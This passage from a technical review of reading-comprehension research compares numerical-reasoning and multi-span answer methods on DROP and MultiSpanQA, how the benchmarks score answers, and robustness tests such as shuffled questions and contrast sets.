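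NumNet's graph contains only numbers that appear in the text. One passage lists the age groups in Saratoga County, New York, and the question is whether more people were "40 and older or 19 and younger". The text doesn't give the two totals needed for the comparison, so the graph has no nodes for them, and NumNet's answer was the younger group. Ran and colleagues call the lack of nodes for such numbers a major limitation.

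*Question Directed Graph Attention Network for Numerical Reasoning over Text* (2020) raises two other objections to NumNet. First, NumNet's graph does not distinguish types of number, so it makes meaningless comparisons, such as between a year and a distance in yards, and it leaves out the people and things that the numbers describe. Second, NumNet doesn't use the question directly when passing information through the graph. The paper's own system, QDGAT, addresses both problems. It reached 87.6 F1 with RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained variant of BERT, and 90.1 with another encoder, ALBERT.

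*NT5?!* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists these scores beside 84.8 for NumNet+, a version of NumNet that also uses RoBERTa. With the same encoder, the improved graph added 2.7 points. Moving from NumNet to NumNet+ added almost 17, most of which probably came from the encoder. A recurring problem in the DROP literature is that papers present a new way of reasoning when a good share of the gain comes from a stronger underlying model.

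### Programs

Andor and colleagues had to add a separate operation for sums of three numbers because their system could not use the result of one sum in another. *Neural Symbolic Reader* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed this restriction. Its system, NeRd, generates a small program one symbol at a time, and any operation can take the result of another as input.

To answer a question about how many people in Lassen County, California, were neither solely white nor solely African American, NeRd generated a program that amounts to DIFF(34895, SUM(25532, 2834)), which gives 6,529. For "Who kicked the longest field goal?" it pairs each kicker with a distance and returns the kicker with the largest one. Unlike NAQANet, NeRd has to point at the things it counts before COUNT adds them up, so a person can see what was counted. This raised F1 on counting questions slightly, from 71.2 to 73.1.

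NeRd scored 81.7 on the test questions, 1.2 points above the calculator system's best single model, without using the extra conversational data. Programs make learning from answers harder, since more combinations can reach the right number by accident. Chen and colleagues found an average of 9.8 programs per arithmetic question. Like Min and colleagues, they trained on the most probable one, but they skipped questions where even that program had a low probability. Such questions often have a wrong reference answer, so no program for them is worth learning. Skipping them raised F1 on the development questions by 6 points. Training on every program that gave the right answer scored 15 points lower than the full method.

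### Practising arithmetic

The other approach is to drop the special heads and let the network do the arithmetic itself. In *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020) argue that models that leave calculation to an external tool can't answer some questions. A system with a calculator can add up the yards a quarterback threw for touchdowns. But to answer "Who threw 45 total yards for touchdowns?", it has to add up the yards for each quarterback, find the total that equals 45 and return that quarterback's name. NAQANet's heads produce either a sum or a span, so they can't use a sum to select a span.

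Their model, GenBERT, can select a span or write out an answer one piece at a time, with every digit as a separate piece. Trained only on DROP, it scored 49.3 F1 on the development questions. DROP has too few examples to teach a network to subtract. So the researchers generated practice material:

- One million bare calculations, such as 517.4 − 17484 − 10071.75 + 1013.21, along with finding the largest number, comparing dates and working with percentages.
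- Two and a half million questions about artificial passages, in which commanders recruit Polish families and householders recruit Japanese ones, and the program that writes the text keeps track of who has how many.

Training on the calculations alone raised the score to 68.2, on the passages alone to 67.8, and on both to 72.3. On the test questions, GenBERT scored 72.4. MTMSN, which has special heads and uses the same size of BERT, scored 72.8 on the development questions, so the extra training worked about as well as a purpose-built design. GenBERT's F1 on SQuAD was 88.6, the same as BERT's, so the training had not made it worse at reading ordinary passages.

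GenBERT learned a narrow range of arithmetic. The researchers chose the practice operations to suit DROP, and in a sample of GenBERT's errors, 43% involved either skills that the practice did not cover or no numerical skill. GenBERT solved between 22% and 28% of arithmetic word problems, and it failed completely on those that required combining more than three numbers. MTMSN also failed on those.

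Yang and colleagues used the same practice material with T5-Small, which generates all its answers as text. It has 60 million parameters, roughly half as many as GenBERT's encoder. Training it on calculations, artificial passages, SQuAD and DROP, in that order, raised its test score from 45.9 to 70.8. Mixing all the material from the start gave 66.5 on the development questions, compared with 70.3 for training in stages.

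| System | Idea | F1 on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | Separate heads for spans, counts and signs | 47.0 |
| NumNet | Graph that orders the numbers | 68.0 |
| NT5 | Practice in stages, small model | 70.8 |
| GenBERT | Practice on artificial data | 72.4 |
| BERT with a calculator | Choice of operations | 80.5 |
| NeRd | Programs | 81.7 |

The ranking is not a fair comparison of ideas because the last two models use a large BERT, GenBERT uses the smaller version and NumNet uses no pretrained language model. The fairest comparison is between GenBERT and MTMSN at the same size, where they score nearly the same.

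### Writing out steps or code

GenBERT and NT5 have to produce the first digit of an answer without first writing out intermediate results. In a sample of 100 of NT5's errors on number questions, 38 answers had at least one digit in the right place. In some of these cases, the model probably read the text correctly but got the arithmetic wrong.

A present-day language model can write its working before it answers. For the Saratoga County question, it could add the groups from 40 upwards:

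7.9 + 8.5 + 8.0 + 7.0 + 6.4 + 13.7 = 51.5

The groups from 5 to 19 add up to 6.3 + 6.7 + 6.5 = 19.5%. The listed groups total 94.4%, so even if everyone else in the county was under five, the younger total would be only 25.1%. The answer is "40 and older".

Each total the model writes becomes part of the text, so the model can use it in the next step like any number in the passage. This removes a limitation of NumNet, whose graph had no place for a total. The model can also answer the question about the quarterback with 45 yards by writing down everyone's total and then picking a name. Designers don't have to decide in advance which operations to allow.

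Written steps can still contain arithmetic errors. The model can avoid these by writing code, such as 60000 * (1 - 0.75), and letting an interpreter run it. NeRd uses the same method with a dozen fixed operations instead of a general programming language, and its score of 81.7 on DROP shows that the method worked even with so few operations. The interpreter guarantees that the result follows from the code, but the code can still misrepresent the passage. If the model writes 60000 * 0.75, it gets 45,000, which is the number of people who left.

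That division matters for DROP in particular because its arithmetic is easy. Running the calculations in code would have fixed few of the mistakes that Dua and colleagues describe. NAQANet's arithmetic was already exact when it wrongly subtracted 15 from 1683, and a program given two ethnic groups in Skopje to count would still return the wrong answer, 2.

Learning from answers also causes the same problem again. A developer who has no worked solutions can let a model write many attempts at each question and train it on those that end in the right number. Some of those attempts will reach that number by the wrong calculation, such as subtracting the length of a field goal from the length of a touchdown pass. Unlike with NAQANet, a person or a second model can read the steps and discard these attempts.

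## Answers made of several spans

A multi-span answer consists of two or more separate spans. One DROP passage gives the number of civilians killed in three villages: 363 in Kavadarci, 230 in Negotino and 40 in Vatasha. The question asks for the villages. BiDAF answered "Negotino and 40 in Vatasha", which leaves out Kavadarci and includes the death toll for Vatasha.

Such questions make up only about 5% of DROP. Li, Vasardani and colleagues (2022), in *MultiSpanQA*, put the share at around 2% in Natural Questions and 10% in Quoref, a dataset whose questions require working out which words refer to the same person or thing. Lists are more common in medicine, where a disease often has several symptoms and treatments. Yoon, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence tagging for biomedical extractive question answering*, sorted 50 questions doctors had asked at work and 50 searches of PubMed,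 a database of medical research. A larger share of these called for a list than in Natural Questions, though the sample was small.

### How the parts of an answer relate

Li and colleagues built a dataset, also called MultiSpanQA, in which every question has at least two answer spans. They labelled how the spans in each answer relate to one another:

| Structure | Share | Question | Spans |
|---|---|---|---|
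| Complete only together | 82.6% | "Which countries does the Danube River flow through?" | Germany, Austria and eight others |
| Alternatives that state different facts | 9.6% | "When was the last year they made the Toyota Matrix?" | 2013; 2014 |
| Alternatives that state the same fact | 4.5% | "When does the Force Unleashed 2 take place?" | Six months after the first game; a year before the first *Star Wars* |
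| Answers to sub-questions | 3.1% | "When was the Battle of Dien Bien Phu and what was the result?" | March to May 1954; a French defeat |
| Parts that share words | 0.2% | "What does Triangle Transit offer?" | Scheduled, fixed-route regional and commuter bus service |

The Danube answer is wrong if it leaves out a country. But even the full list depends on a generous reading, because the passage lists nine of the ten countries as ones the river passes through or borders, without specifying which it only borders.

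Toyota stopped selling the Matrix in the United States in 2013 and in Canada in 2014, so each year is correct for one market. Listing only the two years is not much help, since readers can't tell which year belongs to which country. For the video game, either span fully answers the question. The Dien Bien Phu question combines two questions, and each span answers one of them.

No method that copies spans can produce the bus company's answer. The full list is "scheduled bus service", "fixed-route regional bus service" and "commuter bus service", but the words "bus service" appear only once, at the end.

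### Scoring a list

DROP's exact match counts a list as correct only if the system returns every reference span and no others, in any order. For F1, the scorer pairs each of the system's spans with at most one reference span, computes the usual word-level F1 for each pair, and divides the sum of these scores by the length of the longer list. An unpaired span therefore counts as zero, whether it is missing or extra.

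Dua and colleagues describe the pairing as greedy, meaning it takes good matches one at a time and never revises them. The code, however, seems to find the best overall pairing. The tests for one widely used version of the scorer, available in a copy on Hugging Face, include a check that the pairing is optimal. The file *tatqa_metric.py* on GitHub, which adapts the DROP scorer for another dataset, also looks for the pairing with the highest total score. According to AllenNLP's *quoref* documentation, Quoref's scoring relies heavily on DROP's.

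If a system names only Kavadarci and Negotino, its exact match on DROP is 0 and its F1 is

(1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67

MultiSpanQA counts spans instead of questions. Its exact score treats a span as correct only if it is identical to a reference span. Both villages the system returned are correct, so precision is 2/2. It found two of the three reference spans, so recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.80. The scorer sums the counts over the whole dataset before computing F1, so the Danube question counts about five times as much as a question with two spans.

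MultiSpanQA's partial score is based on the longest string that two spans have in common. For precision, the scorer finds the reference span that best matches each system span and divides the length of the shared string by the length of the system span. For recall, it finds the best match for each reference span and divides by the length of the reference span. This table compares the scores for three imperfect answers, counting every character and ignoring capitals for the partial score:

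| Answer | DROP exact match | DROP F1 | MultiSpanQA exact F1 | MultiSpanQA partial F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kavadarci; Negotino | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| All three villages and Skopje | 0 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| "Kavadarci, 230 in Negotino and 40 in Vatasha" as one span | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.34 |

Adding a wrong village lowers the score less than leaving out a right one. The partial score is also oddly lenient. The first answer gets a little credit for the missing Vatasha because "Vatasha" and "Kavadarci" share the letters "va". The long span in the last row gets full recall because it contains all three names, whereas DROP's metric matches it to only one.

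Neither benchmark's scoring depends on how the spans relate. On MultiSpanQA, a system that gives only 2014 as the Matrix's last year gets a recall of one half, the same as a system that names five of the ten Danube countries. The first answer is arguably correct but the second is plainly incomplete, and Li and colleagues' labels would make it possible to score them differently.

### Why one start and one end are not enough

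Segal and colleagues trained an ordinary start-and-end model on DROP and on Quoref. Its exact match on multi-span questions was 0.0 on both, because a single span can never equal a list of two or more. Its F1 was 37.6 on DROP and 37.4 on Quoref. A model that returns one correct item gets an F1 of 50 if the list has two items and 33 if it has three, so the model could have earned these scores by finding only one item.

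Returning every span that scores above a fixed threshold is an unreliable way to get several answers from a span model, because equally good answers score lower when there are more of them. The model's start probabilities add up to 1, and so do its end probabilities. If it considers all three villages equally good, it can give each one start and end probabilities of 1/3, which multiply to a score of 1/9. Each of the ten Danube countries would score only 1/100. A threshold low enough to include those countries would let in many wrong spans on other questions.

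A second problem with this repair is that "Kavadarci, 230 in Negotino" also scores 1/9, because it begins where one correct answer begins and ends where another ends.

### Predicting the number of spans

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning*, avoided the threshold by having their system, MTMSN, predict how many spans the answer has. It then works through a ranked list:

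1. A classifier reads a summary of the question and passage and picks a number from one to eight.
2. The start and end layers score candidate spans as usual.
3. The system takes the best candidate and deletes all the others that share a word with it.
4. It repeats the last step until it has enough spans or runs out of candidates.

The deletion step comes from computer vision, where it removes duplicate boxes around an object. Suppose the start layer gives Kavadarci 0.3, Negotino 0.4 and Vatasha 0.3, and the end layer gives them the same values. "Negotino" scores highest, at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. "Kavadarci, 230 in Negotino" and "Negotino and 40 in Vatasha" follow at 0.12 each. MTMSN takes "Negotino" and deletes both, which leaves "Kavadarci" and "Vatasha" at 0.09 each. If it has predicted three spans, it returns all three towns, which is the right answer.

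The method is fragile, though. If the start layer had given Kavadarci 0.4 and Negotino 0.3, "Kavadarci, 230 in Negotino" would have ranked first with a score of 0.16, and choosing it would have removed both villages from the list. The system would also have missed the last village if it had wrongly predicted two spans.

MTMSN scored 25.1% exact match and 62.8 F1 on DROP's multi-span questions. A similar system that could return only one span had scored 0 and 22.7. These questions are rare in DROP, so removing MTMSN's method for returning several spans lowered its F1 on the whole development set by only about two points, from 80.5 to 78.4.

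Hu and colleagues also tried different limits on the number of spans, and a limit of eight worked best. They suggest that lower limits made the system miss items and higher ones made it add wrong items.

In a sample of 100 of MTMSN's errors, 13 came from choosing the wrong spans for a list and 8 from predicting the wrong number of spans. For "Which players scored ten or more touchdowns?", it returned the correct number of names, two, but gave Rice instead of Montana. Asked which religious group is the most common in Chennai, it answered "Hindu" and "Tamil", although the question had only one answer and the Tamils are an ethnic group. A model that could return only one span might have got this question right.

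### Tagging every word

Segal and colleagues dropped the start and end layers and had the model label each word as part of the answer or not. Programs that find names in text have long worked this way. In the most common scheme, B marks the first word of an answer span, I marks any further words in it, and O marks words outside the answer. The name "Barack Obama" gets the tags B and I. The model doesn't have to predict the number of spans separately, because it is the number of Bs.

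Training is harder because DROP records the text of each answer but not where it occurs. For the question about who received over 50% of the vote, the passage mentions Barack Obama twice, with 48.4% in 2012 and 50.5% in 2008. Only the second mention supports the answer, but the reference answer is only his name.

The researchers illustrate the problem with the five-word input "X Y Z Y Z" and the answer {X, Z}. The model has to tag X, and it has to tag at least one of the two Zs. Suppose it gives the words these invented probabilities:

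| Tag | X | Y | Z | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| I | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| O | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The probability of a complete tagging is the product of the probabilities of its five tags. Three taggings give the right answer:

| Tagging | Which Z it marks | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B O B O B | Both | 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.087 |
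| B O B O O | The first | 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.306 |
| B O O O B | The last | 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.044 |

Training adds these up and penalizes the model by

−ln(0.087 + 0.306 + 0.044) = −ln 0.437 = 0.83

Adding up the probabilities has the same weakness here as in NAQANet's training, because the model can tag the wrong mention of Obama, the one with 48.4%. This doesn't affect the score on that question, since both mentions give the same string, but it could teach the model to ignore the percentage.

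A string that occurs k times can be marked in 2ᵏ − 1 ways, and the counts for different strings multiply, so an answer with four strings that each occur five times would have 31⁴ = 923,521 valid taggings. But 99.66% of DROP's examples have at most 1,000 valid taggings. For the rest, the researchers marked every occurrence. Doing this for all examples lowered exact match on DROP's span questions from 77.9 to 76.2.

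To answer a question, the model returns the most probable tagging in which no I comes directly after an O. In the example this is B O B O O, which gives X and Z. Segal and colleagues also tried a simpler scheme with only I and O, in which any unbroken run of I tags is one span. This scheme would merge two adjacent answers into one, but answers are almost never adjacent. It did slightly better overall.

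These are the results on DROP's development questions:

| System | Encoder | Multi-span exact match | Multi-span F1 | Single-span exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end only | RoBERTa | 0.0 | 37.6 | 81.5 |
| BERT with a calculator | BERT | 6.2 | 47.0 | 79.8 |
| MTMSN | BERT | 25.1 | 62.8 | 77.5 |
| NeRd | BERT | 51.3 | 77.6 | 76.2 |
| Tagging with start and end | BERT | 53.6 | 76.9 | 80.2 |
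| Tagging alone | RoBERTa | 56.8 | 79.8 | 82.1 |
| Tagging with start and end | RoBERTa | 58.5 | 80.7 | 84.2 |

Tagging alone reached 56.8 exact match on multi-span questions. On single-span questions it scored 82.1, compared with 81.5 for start and end layers, so a developer could use it for all span questions. The calculator system did badly because it could merge at most two spans. When both used BERT, NeRd's programs, which can combine several spans, came close to tagging in exact match and had a slightly higher F1.

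Quoref offers a cleaner comparison with MTMSN's method, because CorefRoBERTa uses that method with an encoder of similar size. CorefRoBERTa got 38.8 exact match on Quoref's multi-span questions, while tagging combined with start and end layers got 59.7. Yoon and colleagues found smaller gains on list questions from BioASQ, a biomedical competition. Tagging improved average F1 by 3.8% and 6.2% in two different years, on test sets with only 88 and 75 list questions. Earlier BioASQ systems needed a tuned threshold and rules for spotting a number in the question.

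When Segal and colleagues read through the errors of their combined system on DROP, they found three main kinds:

- The answer is a span, but finding it takes a calculation or comparison.
- The question states how many items it wants, and the system returns a different number.
- The system splits one span into two.

The system made the first two errors at once on the question "Which two nationalities have the same number of immigrants in Bahrain?" The passage lists 45,000 Pakistanis, 45,000 Filipinos and 8,000 Indonesians, and the system returned all three groups. In another case, it split a clause about Spain's territorial losses directly before the word "territories". The scheme with only I and O tags would have joined the two pieces.

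### MultiSpanQA and its results

Li and colleagues collected multi-span questions that people had actually searched for, unlike those in DROP. They took the questions in Natural Questions with more than one marked short answer and used each question's long answer as the passage. They removed passages with tables, which left about 6,700 questions.

Three trained annotators then checked each one, taking 70 seconds on average. They rejected 3.1% of the questions, rewrote 5.6% and changed the answer spans in 22%. For instance, the original annotators had marked only nine of the ten Danube countries and had been inconsistent about including "The" in "The University of Melbourne". Li and colleagues say such faults are fairly uncommon in Natural Questions as a whole but occur disproportionately in lists. This makes sense, since every extra span is another chance to miss an item or misplace a boundary.

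The finished dataset has 6,536 questions, with 5,230 for training and 653 each for development and testing. Four fifths of the answers have two or three spans, and the longest has 21. When two annotators marked the same questions, their agreement on the spans was 0.86.

Every question in this basic version has a list as its answer, so a system can assume that a list is needed, which it couldn't do in real use. The expanded version adds similar numbers of single-span and unanswerable questions from Natural Questions, bringing the total to 19,608. List answers are still far more common in it than in real searches.

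The first four systems in this table are from the original study, and the other three are later entries on the MultiSpanQA leaderboard:

| System | Encoder | Basic, exact F1 | Basic, partial F1 | Expanded, exact F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One span from the first answer to the last | BERT-base | 0.6 | 40.0 | 6.9 |
| Separate spans above a threshold | BERT-base | 14.4 | 67.6 | 12.7 |
| Tagger | BERT-base | 56.5 | 75.2 | 41.4 |
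| Tagger that also predicts number and structure | BERT-base | 59.3 | 76.3 | 42.3 |
| Tagger | RoBERTa-large | 69.2 | 83.9 | 69.1 |
| Contrastive Span Selector | RoBERTa-large | 71.2 | 82.6 | 71.4 |
| LIQUID (ensemble) | RoBERTa-large | 73.1 | 83.4 | |

The threshold method scored only 14.4, which confirms that picking several spans from a single-span model works poorly. Its partial score of 67.6 is much closer to the tagger's, so it often found roughly the right part of the text but got the span boundaries wrong.

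Li and colleagues had noticed that taggers ignore numbers stated in the question, so their best system also predicts how many spans the answer has. If the tagger marks more spans than predicted, the system keeps only those with the highest confidence, but it can't add spans when there are too few. Their answer-structure predictor was of little use. It was right 84.4% of the time, compared with about 83% for always guessing "complete only together", and it never identified two alternatives that state the same fact.

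A larger encoder helped far more than these additions. Replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-large raised the plain tagger's exact score by 12.7 points, whereas predicting number and structure had added 2.8. The expanded version's single-span and unanswerable questions lowered the BERT-base tagger's score by 15 points but hardly changed the RoBERTa-large tagger's. A later system called SpanQualifier scored 64.4 on the expanded version even with BERT-base. The low scores in the original study therefore reflect the limits of its systems more than the difficulty of the questions.

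Long lists were easier than short ones. On the expanded development questions, exact F1 was 39.4 for one span, 58.7 for two or three, 63.1 for four to seven and 76.7 for more than seven. Li and colleagues explain that a long answer is usually a plain list of similar things, like the Danube countries. On DROP, by contrast, the tagger's performance fell moderately as lists got longer. Some of the difference probably comes from the scoring. If a system gets each item right 90% of the time, independently of the others, its score per span stays at 90% for lists of any length, but DROP's exact match, which requires the whole list to be right, falls from 81% for two items to 35% for ten.

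Exact F1 also varied with the type of answer. It was 72.7 for people and 29.3 for descriptions, such as the purposes of an aircraft carrier. Names have clear boundaries. The annotators also had the most trouble with descriptions.

### Lists from language models

A language model can write a list without tags or a span count. After each item, it either continues or stops. If it were listing the ten countries the Danube flows through and had a 5% chance of stopping after each one, it would reach the tenth only 63% of the time (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63), even if it never named a wrong country.

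Much less is known about how well prompted language models give multi-span answers than about how well trained span models do. The latest entries on the MultiSpanQA leaderboard are from June 2023, and none is a prompted language model. In *How Many Answers Should I Give?*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2023) sorted the questions in three datasets by why they have several answers and compared how different kinds of model handle each type. They write that people handle scattered answers well but that such answers are still challenging for systems.

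A model could output the number of items before listing them. The closest evidence for this idea comes from Li and colleagues' tagger. Training it to predict the number and structure as well as the spans raised exact F1 from 56.5 to 58.3. Making its output match the predicted number then raised F1 by another point, as precision rose from 54.5 to 58.1 and recall fell from 62.6 to 60.5.

A language model that begins with "ten countries" might be less likely to stop at nine, a benefit the tagger's count could not provide. But if there are ten and it begins with "nine", it will probably leave one out, and if it begins with "eleven", it may invent one. The model has to find the items before it can count them, so it may be safer to list them, count them and then check the passage again. Starting with a count makes more sense when the question supplies it, as in "Which two nationalities", because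 the model doesn't have to guess.

Free-text answers also need to be split into separate spans before scoring. According to AllenNLP's documentation, the DROP scorer accepts either a single string or a list of strings. If a model correctly answers "Kavadarci, Negotino and Vatasha" and the evaluator passes this on as one string, the scorer treats it as a single span. It matches that span to one village, with a precision of 1/4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.4, and counts the other two villages as missing. The correct answer then gets an exact match of 0 and an overall F1 of 0.13.

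## Tests with altered questions and passages

High scores on SQuAD 1.1 came partly from shortcuts, and the same could be true of the harder benchmarks. DROP questions are meant to require finding several facts and combining them, but a system can also learn that the most common answer to a "How many" question is 2. Researchers have tested for such shortcuts by destroying information that a reader needs and checking whether the system still answers correctly, or by changing the meaning slightly and checking whether the system's answer changes accordingly. Jia and Liang instead added distractor sentences to SQuAD passages, which left the right answer unchanged.

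### Shuffled questions and unrelated passages

Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, used the destructive method on six DROP systems. Five of them were NAQANet, MTMSN, NeRd, GenBERT and NumNet+, and the sixth was TASE, the tagger that Segal and colleagues built. The test used 5,850 development questions with numbers as answers and 998 that compare two things, such as "which group is larger: households or people?" The researchers damaged the input in three ways:

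- They shuffled the words of the question, either one by one or in chunks of two or three.
- They cut the question down to its first two, three or five words. The full questions average 12 words.
- They replaced the passage with an unrelated one, or with the words "This is a sentence."

| F1 | Undamaged | Shuffled in threes | Shuffled word by word | First five words | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
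| NAQANet | 45.7 | 41.9 | 37.2 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| MTMSN | 78.0 | 72.9 | 50.0 | 22.8 | 11.0 |
| NeRd | 79.0 | 74.4 | 61.1 | 25.7 | 14.4 |
| GenBERT | 73.3 | 69.0 | 55.8 | 19.2 | 11.6 |
| TASE | 79.2 | 71.8 | 34.4 | 23.9 | 16.4 |
| NumNet+ | 79.8 | 73.8 | 45.6 | 22.5 | 9.4 |

When the words were put in random order, NeRd kept 77% of its score and NAQANet kept 81%. Al-Negheimish and colleagues had expected scores close to chance, and they conclude that the systems learned patterns in the benchmark instead of solving the task.

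But the words of a shuffled question are often enough to answer it. One question in the study asks how many years a population took to fall from 10,000 to about 1,100. A shuffled version begins "10000 for from years to decrease it population". Most people could work out what it means, and mixing up the two population figures wouldn't change the answer, because the number of years between them is the same either way. The study has no human scores on shuffled questions, so we can't tell from it how much shuffling would lower a good reader's score.

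The results also give some evidence that the systems were using the shuffled words and not just guessing. A guess is more likely to be right when the passage has few numbers to choose from. With only the first five words of the question, MTMSN scored 30.3 on passages with up to 12 numbers and 16.7 on passages with more than 23, as one would expect from guessing. With all the words in random order, it scored 50.1 and 48.3 on the same two groups. So the systems' weakness is probably that they paid little attention to word order, but many DROP questions can be answered without it.

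Systems can guess some answers from shortened questions. From "How many years did it", a system can infer that it should subtract one date from another, and a short passage may have only a few dates. It can also guess a common answer, since the five most frequent ones cover almost 20% of the data. Given only the first two words, NeRd was exactly right on 17.8% of the questions whose answer was among the ten most common, and on 4.2% of the rest. But even with five words, no system scored more than 26, so most of their success on full questions depended on the rest of the wording.

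### Answering without the passage

When given an unrelated passage, the six systems scored between 9 and 17, and most of that could be luck. A comparison question usually names both possible answers, so picking one at random is right half the time, which adds about 7 points to the score on the whole set. Drawing answers at random according to how often they occur in the training data adds about 2 more. DROP also has no unanswerable questions, so the systems had never learned to abstain and had to give an answer.

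The comparison questions are more informative on their own. Al-Negheimish and colleagues counted how many each system got right with the proper passage, then how many of those it still got right with a random one:

| System | Right with the proper passage (of 998) | Still right with a random passage |
|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 635 | 97.8% |
| NeRd | 758 | 72.0% |
| TASE | 829 | 63.1% |
| GenBERT | 704 | 56.7% |
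| MTMSN | 728 | 56.2% |
| NumNet+ | 807 | 22.2% |

A system that read every passage properly, and flipped a coin when the passage was useless, would keep 50% of its correct answers. MTMSN and GenBERT are close to that, so their figures are little evidence that they ignore the passage. NAQANet, however, still gave 621 of its 635 correct answers without the relevant passage, so it hardly used the passages on these questions. It answered only 64% of all the questions correctly, not far above chance. Its small advantage probably comes from questions like the one about households and people, where anyone can guess that a town has more people than households.

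NumNet+ kept only 22%, well below the coin-flip rate, so it must often have answered with something other than the two options, perhaps a name or number from the new passage. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that its graph of the passage's numbers caused the difference. The result shows that the passage strongly affected NumNet+'s answers, but not that the system understood the right passage when it had it. Its 807 correct answers out of 998 are decent evidence that it often did.

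### Contrast sets

A contrast set is a test question together with a few slightly edited versions of it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, including DROP, BoolQ and Quoref, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). Researchers who knew each dataset well, and in most cases had helped create it, wrote the edits. They usually changed the question or passage just enough to change the right answer. They didn't check which edits caused a model to answer wrongly, so that the results wouldn't depend on one model's weaknesses, as DROP's own questions may depend on BiDAF's.

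One of their DROP examples uses a passage about the Spanish, who regained Bahia in the spring of 1625 and repulsed an attack in the autumn. Suppose the question is which came first, Bahia or the attack. The answer is Bahia, but a system can get there without understanding the dates, by choosing whichever event the passage mentions first or whichever the question names first. Gardner and colleagues had noticed that events in DROP passages usually appear in the order they happened. They made three kinds of edit to such questions, which would affect the two shortcuts as follows:

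| Version | Right answer | First event in the passage | First event in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Bahia | Bahia | Bahia |
| Question names the attack first | Bahia | Bahia | The attack (wrong) |
| Passage mentions the attack first, with the same dates | Bahia | The attack (wrong) | Bahia |
| Passage dates the attack to the previous winter | The attack | Bahia (wrong) | Bahia (wrong) |

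Either shortcut gets two of the four versions right, including the original, so its accuracy would be 50%. Neither gets all four right, so Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which a system answers the original and every edited version correctly. On DROP and Quoref, an answer counts as correct for this purpose if its F1 is above 0.8.

| | DROP | Quoref | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
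| System | MTMSN | XLNet-QA | RoBERTa |
| Edited questions | 947 | 700 | 339 |
| Sets | 623 | 415 | 70 |
| Score on original test questions | 79.9 F1 | 70.5 F1 | 86.1% |
| Score on edited questions | 54.2 F1 | 55.4 F1 | 71.1% |
| Consistency | 39.0% | 29.9% | 59.0% |

MTMSN lost 25.7 points on DROP, the largest loss for any of the ten datasets. Three people needed only about 16 hours to write and check the questions that caused it.

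The consistency figures are not comparable across benchmarks, because a DROP set has about 1.5 edited questions on average and a BoolQ set has almost five. RoBERTa's 59% on BoolQ is therefore better than it looks. If its mistakes had been random, it would have got only about 17% of the sets completely right. Its errors were concentrated in certain sets, so it seems to have handled some passages well across all their questions and others poorly.

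### Were the edited questions just harder?

A system might lose points on a contrast set because the editors made the questions harder, and some of the edits to DROP did exactly that. The researchers added reasoning steps to questions about history and census passages, which originally had fewer steps than the football questions. They also reversed the meaning of words, for instance from "shortest" to "longest", and turned some "How many countries" questions into "Which countries". They sorted 100 of the edited questions by type and scored MTMSN on each:

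| Edit | Share | MTMSN's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reasoning steps | 38% | 67.5 |
| Reversed or changed meaning | 37% | 53.2 |
| Changed order of events | 25% | 47.3 |

The extra steps hurt MTMSN least, though they should have hurt it most if difficulty were the main cause. It did worst when the editors changed the order of events, which adds no steps, and its score there was no better than picking one of the two events at random. This fits the shortcut in the Bahia example. The sample has only 25 such questions, but the 20-point gap is large.

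The middle row is harder to interpret because changing "How many countries" to "Which countries" changes the answer from a number to a list, and MTMSN was already poor at lists. Some of the drop in performance there may reflect this weakness rather than reliance on a shortcut.

Gardner and colleagues also had people answer edited questions for four of the ten datasets. On Quoref, human F1 fell from 95.2 to 88.4, while XLNet-QA's fell from 70.5 to 55.4. The edits therefore made Quoref somewhat harder or less clear, which might account for up to half of XLNet-QA's drop. In one Quoref passage, the agent Matt Helm has to stop "the sinister Tung-Tze, armed with spy gadgets", and the question is who has the gadgets. "Armed with spy gadgets" could describe either man. The edited version adds "even though he is" before "armed", which points to Tung-Tze, but a careful reader could still be unsure.

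Nobody measured how many points people lose on the edited versions of DROP or BoolQ. If people lost as many points on DROP's edited questions as on Quoref's, MTMSN's loss on DROP would still be about 19 points larger than theirs.

A high score on a contrast set is less conclusive than a low one. Gardner and colleagues point out that editors can write only a few of the possible variations, so a system that gets them all right may still fail on others. They recommend publishing contrast sets with new benchmarks, before anyone has built a system to suit the original questions.

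### Language models on DROP

MTMSN and the other systems in these studies date from 2019 and 2020. Language models have since come much closer to the human F1 of 96.4 on DROP. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its model, which was trained to reason at length, reached an F1 of 92.2 with three worked examples in the prompt, the highest of the six models compared. DROP is still useful for comparing weaker models. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, uses it to test base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and their scores range from 29.9 to 71.7.

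The remaining gap between the best models' scores and the human score may have little to do with reading. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 250 DROP questions to a range of leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They threw out 41 questions as badly written or too open-ended and corrected the reference answers to six more. In one of these six, a battle ends on 29 September and three men are executed on 10 October. The reference answer put the executions 12 days after the battle, but the correct answer is 11. On average, 77% of the models' apparent mistakes on the 250 questions were due to faults like these.

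This leaves 209 questions on which a wrong answer is really the model's fault. The next table sets the errors that Vendrow and colleagues counted on them beside the F1 scores from the DeepSeek report:

| Model | F1 on DROP | Errors on the 209 checked questions |
|---|---|---|
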